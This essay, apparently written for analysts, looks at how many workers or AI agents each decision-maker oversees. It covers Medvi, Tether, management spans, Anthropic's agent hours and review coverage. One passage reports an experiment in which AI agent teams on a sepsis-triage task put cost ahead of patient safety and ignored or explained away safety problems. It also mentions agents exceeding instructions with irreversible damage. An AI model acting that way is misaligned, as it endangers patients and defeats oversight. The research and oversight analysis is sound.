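These are allegations, and the spam case was only two weeks old when the profile appeared. Affiliates can make it hard to work out whom to sue. Health API Guy, a health technology newsletter, describes another case, over text messages, in which the plaintiff seems to have sued the wrong company, although links in the messages led to medvi.org.

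### Whether the small staff caused the failures

Two people could not have checked all this advertising by hand. If it takes 15 minutes to confirm that a doctor exists and that an advertisement's medical claims are sound, checking 5,000 advertisements would take 1,250 hours, or almost 16 weeks with both brothers working full-time. Affiliates would be posting new advertisements during that time.

Medvi made other mistakes that look like those of a company with too few people. Its chatbot sometimes invented prices, which Gallagher honoured, or offered hair-loss drugs that Medvi did not sell. Customers who asked for a person reached Gallagher's mobile phone, and he took more than 1,000 of these calls before the two platforms' programs took over. Telecare Aware reports that changing a digit in the link to a customer's intake form exposed other people's records. A company with a lawyer and a security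 engineer on staff might have answered the first lawsuit and caught the faulty links.

A shortage of staff doesn't explain the false images, however. Gallagher acknowledged to the New York Times that Medvi's first website had before-and-after weight-loss photographs from around the internet with the faces changed. He was just launching the company and had few or no customers, so he wasn't too busy to notice what was on the site. Reporters found the false doctors with a keyword search, so Medvi didn't need a large compliance department to find them. A rule that affiliates could use only approved advertisements would also have kept out many of them without anyone reading all 5,000 advertisements.

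Companies with larger staffs have faced similar accusations. *The doctors weren't real. The €400 million business was* (Silverman, 2026) traces more than 70 false doctors and health experts to a network around Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian company that sells health apps. Kilo's revenue in 2025 was €404 million, close to Medvi's, and it spent more than €200 million on marketing. It had marketing employees, and the network included dozens of companies, but the tactic was much the same. Both businesses depended on selling health products to strangers through online advertising, which gave them a strong reason to invent doctors whatever the size of their staff.

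The FDA warned other companies too. It wrote to at least one other telehealth company on the same day (FDA, *Viv Health, Inc. dba VIV RX*, 2026), and Moon, Alkire and Close name Medvi among 29 companies that apparently received such letters. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA takes aim at misleading online claims for compounded GLP-1 drugs* (2026) counts more than 40 letters in late 2025 and another 25 in June 2026. This suggests the practice was common in the industry, but many of the recipients may also have been small, so we can't tell from the letters whether company size matters.

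Hims & Hers is a better test because it has far more employees. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), California and Utah sued it for allegedly misleading customers about privacy and subscriptions, according to Physicians Practice's *An odor of mendacity* (2026). The company called the claims baseless (HLTH, 2026). The alleged conduct differs from Medvi's, and there is no sign that Hims & Hers invented thousands of doctors. But the lawsuit makes it hard to argue that 2,440 more employees would have kept Medvi out of trouble.

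A small staff may matter more because it leaves fewer people who can object. Silverman's investigation relied partly on former Kilo employees, one of whom described the company's weight-loss promises as impossible. Medvi has few if any former employees, and its only employee besides the founder is his brother. Its contractors could complain, but each sees only part of the business and can lose the work at short notice. This is a small example of Kulveit and colleagues' argument that institutions answer to people partly because they need people's labour.

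Gallagher could have changed Medvi's website, dropped an affiliate or stopped selling a product at any time. The fall in advertisements after reporters called suggests that he or his affiliates could act quickly when they had a reason to. Medvi is therefore poor evidence that people are losing control to machines. Gallagher seems to have had a great deal of control and very little supervision, while his AI tools and affiliates let him reach many more people than he could have alone.

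### Tether and the power to freeze money

Medvi relied on other companies more than its small payroll suggested. Tether, which issues the world's largest stablecoin, also has few employees but keeps a very important power for itself. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, in this case one US dollar, and Tether backs its tokens with reserves, mainly US government debt. At the start of 2026 it had around 300 employees and about $190 billion in reserves, or more than $600 million per employee. That is slightly more than BlackRock's assets per employee and far less than those of Norway's fund.

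Unlike an asset manager, Tether can also stop its customers from using their money. The token's software lets the company blacklist any account, which freezes the tokens in it. Tether has frozen billions of dollars' worth, often at the request of police, and can do so anywhere in the world without a local bank's cooperation. This can help victims of theft recover their money, but it also makes people in many countries depend on the judgement of a company in which they have no vote.

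Reserves per employee barely reflect this power. On Ethereum, one of the main networks that carry the token, several people who hold separate digital keys must approve a freeze. If Tether doubled its staff to 600, its reserves per employee would halve, but the same few people would still hold the keys.

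## Companies with fewer managers: people and AI agents per manager

Medvi has had a tiny staff from the start. Many larger companies are instead cutting managers, so each remaining manager has more people to direct. HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026) names Amazon, Google and Microsoft among these companies. These cuts raise L/D, the number of workers per decision-maker, so they can raise a company's reach ratio even when its output doesn't change.

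### How many people report to one manager

Since 2013, the polling company Gallup has measured how many people report directly to American managers. Harter's *Span of Control* puts the average at 12.1 in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and nearly 50% higher than in 2013. That implies an average of about eight in 2013, so around 70% of the increase since 2013 had happened by 2024, before most companies had AI agents to manage.

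The median manager still has five to six direct reports. The average rose in 2025 mainly because more managers had teams of 25 or more, and 13% of managers now do. Those managers direct at least a quarter of the employees. At the average of 12.1 people per manager, 100 managers would direct 1,210 people, and the 13 with large teams would direct at least 325 of them.

Harter recommends that managers give each employee meaningful feedback every week, and thinks 15 to 30 minutes is enough. Managers spend a median of 40% of their time on their own work, which leaves 24 hours of a 40-hour week for managing. Weekly feedback would take three to six hours for 12 people and 12.5 to 25 hours for 50, so a manager who gave 50 people half an hour each would need more than the 24 hours available.

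Meta planned teams of about that size in March 2026. *Meta’s new AI team has 50 engineers per boss* (Zillman, 2026) describes a new applied AI engineering division with 50 employees for each manager. The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division* gives the figure as "up to 50", in which case the average would be lower. LeadDev's *Meta’s new AI unit takes flat management structures to the extreme* (2026) connects the plan to a broader push for flatter teams by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

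It is hard to tell how much of this is due to AI. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) cites research by Ewens and Giroud on more than 3,100 US public companies, which found that firms reduced management layers after adopting AI. That timing is consistent with AI causing the reductions, but early adopters may also be the companies most eager to cut costs. Amazon has given lower costs as one reason for having fewer managers, according to Harter.

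### Startups built around AI

New companies have no existing management layers to remove, so they give some idea of how founders organise a business when AI is available from the start. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) studied startups that joined Y Combinator, an American accelerator, between 2020 and 2024. They classified each one by whether its founders had built it around AI, then used workforce records to compare it with startups from the same industry and cohort. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* gives the sample as nearly 2,900 companies and adds details from the full paper.

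| Measure | AI-native startups compared with others |
|---|---|
| Employees | 25% fewer |
| Engineers as a share of staff | 13% higher |
| Managers as a share of staff | About 15% lower |
| Entry-level workers as a share of staff | About 15% lower |
| Hierarchy | Half a seniority level flatter |
| Company valuation | Comparable |

Before these adjustments, the average AI startup had about 13 workers and the average non-AI startup had 42, but most of that difference comes from industry and age. Kim and Koning also looked at tens of thousands of other venture-backed companies, where the AI startups were only 12% smaller.

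If managers make up 20% of an ordinary startup, there are four other employees per manager. A share 15% lower would be 17%, or 4.9 other employees per manager. But a company with 13 people needs little hierarchy whatever it sells, so part of the difference may come from size.

AI tools that help employees work faster don't seem to explain the smaller staffs. Job postings at AI-native startups named tools such as the coding assistant Cursor about 2.6 times as often, but this did not predict a smaller headcount after controlling for other factors. Startups that put AI into the product itself had about 10 fewer employees than comparable companies. One of them, FazeShift, has a team of ten and automates invoicing and debt collection for its customers. A conventional supplier would typically need a much larger staff to do this. The number of people per manager at FazeShift leaves out most of the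 work its software does.

Kim and Koning interpret similar valuations at companies with fewer employees as a sign that each person creates more value. But the results are correlations, and the valuations may partly reflect investors' hopes, as Safe Superintelligence's did.

### Two theories of what limits a span

When a company removes a layer of managers, the remaining managers must supervise more people on average. A company with 4,096 front-line workers and four layers of managers needs an average span of 8 people per manager, because 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096. With three layers, it needs an average span of 16, and the number of managers falls from 585 to 273. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves, within a mathematical model, that the availability of AI never increases the best number of layers. When AI reduces that number, average spans widen in this way. The calculation doesn't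 show whether managers can cope with 16 people each.

In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to explain the limit by counting the relationships a manager has to keep track of. For n subordinates, his formula gives

n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

With five subordinates, a manager has 5 relationships with them individually and 75 with one of them accompanied by one or more of the others. The subordinates have another 20 among themselves, because Graicunas counted each pair in both directions. The total is 100, and with eight subordinates it is 1,080.

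The formula greatly overstates a manager's work because it counts every relationship that could exist and gives each the same weight, whether it involves daily conversation or none. Most of the possible groups never meet, and many that do don't need the manager. Under the formula, a manager with 25 subordinates has about 419 million relationships, yet 13% of the managers in Gallup's survey have teams at least that large.

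The economist Luis Garicano proposed a more useful theory in 2000, which counts questions instead. Workers handle the common problems and pass up only those they can't solve. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, give a simple version. Let F be the share of problems that workers solve themselves, and let h be the share of a manager's working time that it would take to help one worker with all of their problems. Each worker then takes up h(1 − F) of a manager's time, so one manager can handle

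span = 1 / (h(1 − F))

Suppose each worker meets 40 problems a week, each question takes the manager half an hour to answer, and everyone works 40 hours. Helping one worker with all 40 problems would take 20 of the manager's 40 hours, so h is 0.5. The table shows what happens if better training or software raises F from 0.8 to 0.95.

| | F = 0.8 | F = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per worker each week | 8 | 2 |
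| Manager's time per worker each week | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Span | 10 | 40 |
| Problems the whole team meets each week | 400 | 1,600 |
| Problems that reach the manager | 80 | 80 |

The manager is equally busy in both cases but sees 5% of the team's problems instead of 20%. Workers now make the other decisions themselves, so humans are still in control and, if anything, that control is less concentrated.

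Small changes in these assumptions can sharply reduce the span. If F is 0.9 instead of 0.95, the 40 workers ask 160 questions a week and the manager needs 80 hours to answer them. The questions that remain may also be harder. If each takes an hour, the span at F = 0.95 is 20, only twice the original. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* models a similar limit, in which AI speeds up routine coordination but some decisions still need a minimum amount of a person's time. In a newsroom, AI can draft routine briefs, but an editor has to decide whether to publish a contested story.

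### Technologies that move authority up or down

Garicano's theory predicts that information technology and communication technology have opposite effects on who decides. Software that makes information easier to find lets workers solve more problems themselves, so each manager can supervise more people. Technology that makes it easier to ask the boss gives workers less reason to learn, so they solve fewer problems themselves. Managers then get more questions but spend less time on each, so the number of people they can supervise could rise or fall.

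Suppose an internal network halves the time per question, which lowers h from 0.5 to 0.25, and F falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The span is still 10, but managers now decide 40% of problems instead of 20%. A company's span can therefore stay the same while a lot of authority moves up the hierarchy.

Bloom and colleagues tested the theory on about 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 their interviewers phoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without head office's approval, who decided on hiring, new products and marketing, and how many people reported to them. The researchers then matched the answers to a commercial database of the technology each firm used.

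| Technology | What it was associated with |
|---|---|
| Enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that joins up a company's data | Plant managers' autonomy higher by 0.19 standard deviations |
| Internal networks (intranets) | Plant managers' autonomy lower by 0.19 standard deviations |
| Computer-aided design and manufacturing | Plant managers' spans wider by about 28% |
| Computer-aided design and manufacturing | Workers more likely, by about 10 percentage points, to control their own pace and tasks |
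| Internal networks (intranets) | No clear difference in plant managers' spans |

The typical plant manager had about seven direct reports, so a 28% increase is roughly two more people. The 28% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 61%, because only about 3% of the firms used computer-aided design and manufacturing.

Firms that give plant managers more freedom might also be more likely to buy ERP, so Bloom and colleagues estimated ERP's effect using each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP supplier, has its headquarters. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP, for reasons that presumably had little to do with how they were managed. With this method, ERP still increased autonomy, but the estimate was almost ten times as large and came from only 161 firms. The result is decent evidence that ERP increases autonomy,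 but weak evidence of how much.

AI can work as either kind of technology. A chatbot that answers a technician's questions raises F, while a tool that summarises every technician's day for head office makes it easier for head office to decide. AI can also take over routine problems that workers used to solve on their own. Bloom and colleagues show that in this case the exceptions still go to managers. A company that automated only such work would need fewer workers but just as many managers, so its spans would narrow.

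### When AI agents don't know when to ask

Garicano's formula assumes that workers recognise the problems they can't solve. An AI agent may get a problem wrong without noticing, and a company that estimates F from how rarely its agents ask for help will count those mistakes as solved problems. If the agents never asked, its estimate of F would be 1, and the formula would set no limit on how many agents one person could manage.

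In the example above, suppose 40 agents replace the 40 workers and also take 5% of their problems to the manager. They settle the other 1,520 problems each week on their own. If they get 5% of those wrong, they make 76 mistakes a week that never reach the manager. People also hide problems or fail to spot them, but an employer usually has some idea from experience how often its staff do so.

If the manager also checks the agents' work, at three minutes per check, each agent needs about 1.9 hours of checking a week on top of an hour of questions, and the span falls from 40 agents to about 14. An agent that works around the clock at the same pace runs into 4.2 times as many problems, which reduces the span to about three. Robotics researchers use a related formula, called fan-out, to estimate how many robots one operator can handle.

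Companies can also put an AI manager between people and agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money. Anthropic later used improved models and better oversight tools, including a second agent as "CEO", and the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Several things changed between the two versions, so it's unclear how much the AI manager helped.

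### Experiments with teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested AI managers more systematically. It compared a single agent with a team of one manager agent and eight coder agents on the same tasks, using five Anthropic models. The manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each coder.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Those treatments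 alone would cost an average of $1,080 across all 100 patients.

The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. The table gives the difference between the team's and the single agent's average scores, each from about 30 runs.

| Model | Team's score compared with a single agent (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Opus 4.1 | About −5 |
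| Sonnet 4.6 | About −1 |

A drop of 59 points means missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis. The teams' programs saved money by sending more patients home, so the teams in effect put the business goal first. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap here but the smallest on another of the study's tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that an operator can't use tests of a single agent to predict how a team of the same agents will behave.

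They attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Psychologists have long studied this in human bystanders. A coder agent working on one part of the program might never run the whole program, and so never find out that the program missed sick patients. Agents that did find out sometimes ignored the problem, explained it away or treated it as someone else's job.

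The coders couldn't message one another, so the team had only eight of Graicunas's 1,080 relationships, the links between the manager and each coder. A group chat made many more of these relationships possible, but it helped only partly, and only with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, even when instructed to look for safety problems.

The researchers also tried a rule much like Garicano's, which required coders to take any safety concern to the manager, but it didn't close the gap on the sepsis task either. The rule can't help if no coder runs the finished program, because then nobody has a concern to report. Garicano's model leaves out such problems because it assumes that each problem first comes to a particular worker.

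The teams reliably got back to the level of a single agent only when the manager both wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any part of the program. Telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible for safety didn't work. The manager in these experiments was an AI, so the results don't show how a person managing eight agents would do. But they suggest that the number of agents per manager matters less than whether someone has the job of testing the finished work and the authority to fix it.

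### Legal responsibility for many agents

The law usually requires a responsible person or company too, but when agents act, that party can be hard to identify. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current technical standards can establish that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for what it did. They argue that agents act too fast and in too many places for courts to determine responsibility afterwards, and that many directors don't know which agents their staff use.

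Blycha and colleagues don't think companies can escape liability by calling their agents unpredictable. In published incidents, agents have already exceeded their instructions and done irreversible damage, so a company ought to know that this can happen. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether its exact course was. They conclude that a responsible director can't approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

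Responsibility can also be split between companies. The European Union's AI Act divides duties among a model's developer, the company that builds a system on the model and the organisation that uses the system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this works poorly for agents, because the Act was written for stable systems and clearly separated roles. They also say its rules on human oversight are a bad fit for systems meant to work largely without people. Many agents may not count as high-risk under the Act, and the EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

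Making one person liable gives them a reason to be careful, but no extra time. Someone responsible for 100 of the agents in the earlier example would need 290 hours a week to answer their questions and check their work. Blycha and colleagues therefore want to supplement the human span of control with judgement written in advance. Each agent would be registered to a legal person, and software would check the agent's actions against legal rules while the agent worked.

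These rules are preset limits. Like BlackRock's voting guidelines, they can cover far more decisions than their writers could review, but people still have to settle the difficult questions first. In the sepsis task, a rule could have blocked any program that caught fewer than 95% of cases, but only after someone had decided that catching cases mattered more than keeping the cost under $1,000 per patient.

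## Anthropic: revenue per employee and the hours its AI agents work

Anthropic, whose models ran the vending machine and the sepsis experiments, had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026. Its revenue per employee over the previous 12 months was more than $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. These figures come from the registration papers it filed to sell shares to the public, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

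In October 2026 the company also published a study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) measured how many hours the staff's AI agents work and estimated how long it would take to read what the agents write. Readers can therefore set Anthropic's revenue per employee beside a rough measure of review coverage.

### Why the figures for revenue per employee differ

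DoNews' *Anthropic人均创收达Meta、谷歌高速增长期2-4倍* (2026), an AI-generated news brief, reports that the workforce study put revenue per employee at about $9 million in April 2026. The ratio is very unlikely to have fallen between April and September, when sales were rising fast, so the two figures were probably calculated with different methods.

Multiplying 5,300 employees by $6.6 million gives about $35 billion. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17 billion in the third quarter, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That leaves about $1.7 billion for the last quarter of 2025. The filing's ratio is therefore the past year's revenue divided by the number of staff on the last day of that year. This lowers the ratio at a company that is hiring quickly, because someone who joined in September 2026 counts as a full employee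 but had no part in most of the year's sales.

Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes Wilmers and colleagues as writing that Anthropic had tripled in size in a year. That would mean roughly 1,770 employees in September 2025. The table shows the ratio calculated in three ways from this estimate.

| Method | Revenue | Staff | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past 12 months, staff at the end | $35 billion | 5,300 | $6.6 million |
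| Past 12 months, average of staff at the start and end | $35 billion | 3,535 | $9.9 million |
| Third quarter times four, staff at the end | $68 billion | 5,300 | $12.8 million |

The $9 million for April is probably a run rate, like the figure in the third row. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박, 2026) summarizes the study's methods and mentions financial and staff records for the 12 months to April 2026, which would suggest revenue over that period instead. But if monthly sales rose steadily, revenue for those 12 months was at most about $15 billion. At $9 million per employee, that implies fewer than 1,700 employees, below the company's likely headcount seven months earlier.

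The study also finds that Anthropic's revenue per employee is two to four times that of Google and Meta when they were five years old. DoNews gives inflation-adjusted figures of $2.55 million for Meta and $2.11 million for Google. Anthropic's $9 million is 3.5 times Meta's figure and 4.3 times Google's. A figure of around $5 million would account for the bottom of the range, so the study may have used both past revenue and a run rate.

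Comparisons with today's large companies have similar problems.

| Company | Revenue per employee | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $6.6 million | 12 months to September 2026, staff at the end |
| Nvidia | $5.1 million | Annual report |
| Meta | $3.2 million | Press estimate, 2026 |
| Google | $2.5 million | Press estimate, 2026 |

The Nvidia figure comes from Epoch AI, and the estimates for Meta and Google come from Business Insider, as cited in 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*. Anthropic seems to lead this table only because Nvidia's annual report is older. iProUP's *Anthropic supera a Apple y Meta con u$s6,6 millones de ingresos* (2026) places Anthropic above Apple, Meta and Amazon but behind Nvidia. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's ratio as remarkably high too, though it can only approximate it.

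### Machines and demand

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion (55% of revenue) on compute and infrastructure and $3.2 billion (19%) on personnel. If it bought all that compute from other companies, its value added was at most 45% of revenue, or about $3 million per employee based on the filing's ratio of revenue to employees.

The personnel share is also falling quickly. Staff costs were more than twice revenue in 2023, according to 杨, but only 15% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Low pay doesn't explain the decline, since Anthropic's staff cost about $320,000 each in the third quarter, mostly in stock.

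Revenue per employee rose 4.7-fold in a year because revenue grew about 14-fold while staff tripled. Part of this growth may come from agents that help employees do more. But once a company has trained a model, it can serve more customers by adding chips, with hardly any extra staff. A 20% increase in Anthropic's sales would therefore have raised revenue per employee by nearly 20%, even if no employee used an agent.

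The third quarter shows that revenue per employee can be high while the company loses money. Anthropic took in more revenue in those three months than in the previous six, yet it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the loss to $5 billion spent on short-term computer rentals. Those rentals presumably let Anthropic serve more customers or train more models, so they may have raised revenue per employee while eliminating the profit.

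The cost figures can't fully separate the effect of machines from the effect of demand, because compute spending presumably covers customers' use, the training of new models and the agents that employees run. But they show that the $6.6 million is more accurately described as the output of one person plus several million dollars' worth of rented computers, at a time when demand for what those computers produced was high.

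Rijo also reports that Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of compute. That is about $169 million for each of its 5,300 employees, very few of whom can have had a say in it. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. If only those seven count as decision-makers, revenue is $5 billion per person.

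Even that count leaves out a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, so the founders' votes don't give them full control. Employees get shares that can vote only on limited matters. Control is concentrated, as it is at Telegram, but at Anthropic two small groups, the founders and the trustees, can check each other.

### Six agent hours for every human hour

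By August 2026, Anthropic's agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked, or 240 agent hours per employee in a 40-hour week. 박 reports that the ratio was 19 to 1 in the research departments.

Wilmers and colleagues counted only agents that employees personally started and directed. They added the hours of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of its task. They counted time spent generating text or using tools as work, but excluded waits of more than 30 minutes. They calculated human hours by multiplying the headcount by 40 hours a week.

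The ratio depends on these choices. If Anthropic's employees work 50 hours a week, it is 4.8 to 1. But 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* notes that the count leaves out agents that run entirely on their own, so the ratio for all agents must be higher than 6 to 1.

Agent hours are also an odd unit because they depend on chip speed. If Anthropic moved its agents to chips that ran twice as fast, the agents would finish the same work in half the time and the ratio would fall to 3 to 1. But employees would have the same amount of work to check, and would have to check it sooner.

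The agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person. One employee described this as "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) used as his title. It isn't clear whether the six hours include waits of less than 30 minutes. If they do, the agents were active for less than six hours per human hour, but probably for at least 1.2, which is 20% of six.

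When an agent stops to wait for an answer, a person has the chance to redirect it. But the waiting also gives a company an obvious reason to have its agents ask less often. If Anthropic cut the waiting from 80% of session time to 20%, the same sessions would contain four times as much agent work, and the same number of people would have to oversee it.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), citing a Guardian article, reports that outside researchers have questioned the study's motives and framing. Anthropic published the study ten days before filing to sell shares, and it sells the agents that the study credits with raising output. The underlying data are not public. These are good reasons to be careful with the productivity findings, but less so with the reading loads, which don't obviously flatter a company that presents itself as careful about AI.

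### How long it would take to read the output

Wilmers and colleagues converted the agents' output into reading time. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The study assumes 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so

hours to read = tokens × 0.75 / (250 × 60)

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results for four groups of departments. The last two columns of the table are derived from these results.

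| Department | Hours to read one person's weekly agent output | Words | Share readable in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 180,000 | 100% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 390,000 | 100% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 645,000 | 93% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 6.4 million | 9% |

A marketing employee could read everything in less than a third of the week. An engineer who did nothing else would get through 9%. Hochstein points out that a week has only 168 hours, so even an engineer who read around the clock would fall far behind. If Anthropic cut the agents' waiting time as in the example above, the engineer would get through only about 2%.

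In the formula for review coverage, D × H is 40 hours and N × t is 424, which gives 9%. That isn't a reliable estimate of coverage, because an engineer doesn't need to read everything. An agent that fixes a bug may produce pages of notes, failed attempts and test results before it arrives at a ten-line change. If only 5% of the output ends up in the finished code and its explanation, an engineer could read that part in about 21 hours a week.

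A proper code review takes longer than reading at 250 words a minute. If it takes three times as long, the 21 hours become 64, and an engineer who spent a whole working week on it would cover 63%. One who spent ten hours a week would cover 16%. Both the 5% and the factor of three are guesses, but only quite generous guesses would bring coverage near 100%.

Ten hours may also be optimistic, because the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. The increase is 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes this partly to the company's growth and partly to people spending more of their time on coordination and decisions.

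### How people oversee agents they can't read

Anthropic's employees have responded by building tools that monitor the agents for them, which Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work. To measure it, they ran an automatic classifier on 2,000 one-line summaries of chats with Claude. The classifier counted chats about planning and reviewing other agents' work, monitoring the agents, writing reusable instructions for them or documenting how to work with them. These chats rose from 10% to 22% of the total.

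Bot Mutiny describes the 22% as a share of employees' time, but the sample consists of chats. An employee who uses Claude for half the day and spends 22% of that time on meta-work would spend 11% of the day on it. Even so, the share has more than doubled, and Hochstein reports that it is highest among infrastructure teams, at 29%.

Hochstein lists several kinds of meta-work from the study. Some employees have one agent sort other agents' requests, some give their agents performance reviews, and some have one agent check another's work. Sorting matters because the agents are bad at conveying what is urgent. One engineer compared them to children who use the same tone to ask for help with a juice box and with a bleeding finger.

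Garicano's theory of spans also depends on the manager answering the important questions first. If an engineer has 50 requests waiting and one concerns an agent about to delete the wrong files, the engineer may well approve a dozen trivial ones before getting to it. Hochstein connects this to research on automation by Klein, Woods and colleagues, who argued over 20 years ago that a machine can't work well in a team without some model of what the people in it are doing and intend to do.

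Having agents review other agents saves the most human time, but it's risky to assume this works, since such review didn't make the teams in the sepsis experiments as safe as a single agent. A reviewing agent built on the same model may also miss the same errors as the first agent.

People outside Anthropic face the same difficulty, often with less expertise. In 2026, Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 interactive coding sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026, to study whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. Users of the company's coding tool spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A person who can't read code can run the finished program and see whether it does what they wanted, but they are much less likely to notice that it stores passwords without encrypting them. Their review coverage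 for such faults is close to zero, however many hours they spend.

Skilled reviewers may also become scarcer. The share of junior people among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between early 2025 and mid-2026, and their share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In an April 2026 survey that Token Runner quotes, about a third of machine learning team managers and a fifth of software team managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

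These are shares of a company that tripled in size, so the number of junior technical staff probably still grew. But Hochstein is worried about the whole industry, where senior engineers start out as junior ones. Other companies are moving in a similar direction. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) found few layoffs but reduced hiring in interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude. If hiring stays low for a decade, D in the coverage formula could shrink even at companies that want more review.

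### Whether unread code is worse

The best reply to the reading-load figures is that nobody has to read most of the output if it is good. Wilmers and colleagues compared code that agents wrote with code that people wrote. To make the comparison fair, they matched code by the person who submitted it, the month and the part of the codebase. As 박 describes it, they then used several signs of poor quality:

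- deletion within 90 days
- deletion as part of a bug fix
- an explicit revert, in which someone undoes the change
- comments that turn off automatic style checks or mark unfinished work
- tests that pass and fail unpredictably.

They found no difference in how often people deleted or reverted the two kinds of code. This is better evidence than an opinion survey because it records what happened to the code. It also weakens the simplest worry, that engineers are approving large amounts of obviously bad code.

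Engineers at Anthropic each submitted 5.1 times as many code changes in 2026 as in December 2025. If the same share of those changes is faulty, each engineer is now responsible for about five times as many faults but has no extra time to find them.

Reverts and bug fixes also reflect only the faults that somebody found. Code with a subtle security hole that takes two years to find still looks good after 90 days. If people read agent-written code less closely, a smaller share of its faults would be recorded, so it could have the same revert rate as human-written code but a higher rate of faults.

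Some of the extra output may matter little. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, and gave convenient but inessential dashboards as an example. A fault in such a dashboard probably does little harm, so it would make sense to review its code less carefully than the code that handles customers' payments.

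The study's productivity findings have another weakness. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who took up agents with 74 who had not, and found that code output rose a lot after adoption. They tracked the same people over time, which removes fixed differences between engineers. But they caution that engineers chose when to adopt, so some may have started using agents just as they began a project that needed a lot of new code.

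### Sampling instead of reading everything

A company that can't check every change can check some at random. Let p be the share of changes that are faulty and n the number that reviewers check. The probability that they find no faults is

(1 − p)^n

If 1% of changes had something wrong with them, the probability of 300 clean checks in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So a company that checks 300 random changes and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. For n clean checks, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

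The same 300 checks are enough for 10,000 changes or 10 million, provided that the sample is random. At 15 minutes each, they take 75 hours, so ten engineers could finish them in a day. This is the strongest argument against treating low coverage as a loss of control. The company would still know roughly how often its agents made ordinary mistakes even if output per person grew a thousandfold and coverage fell almost to zero.

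Sampling becomes impractical for rare faults. The table shows how many consecutive fault-free checks a company would need to rule out different fault rates with 95% confidence.

| Fault rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 75 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 750 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7,500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 750,000 hours |

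At 1,800 hours a year, the work in the third row would take one reviewer more than four years, and the work in the last row would take 417 people a year. Many rare faults are harmless, such as a spelling mistake in one change out of 10,000, but sometimes a single fault can be a disaster. Suppose a company makes 100,000 changes a year and one in 10,000 destroys customers' data. It would have ten such disasters a year, but 300 random checks would have only a 3% chance of including any of the changes responsible.

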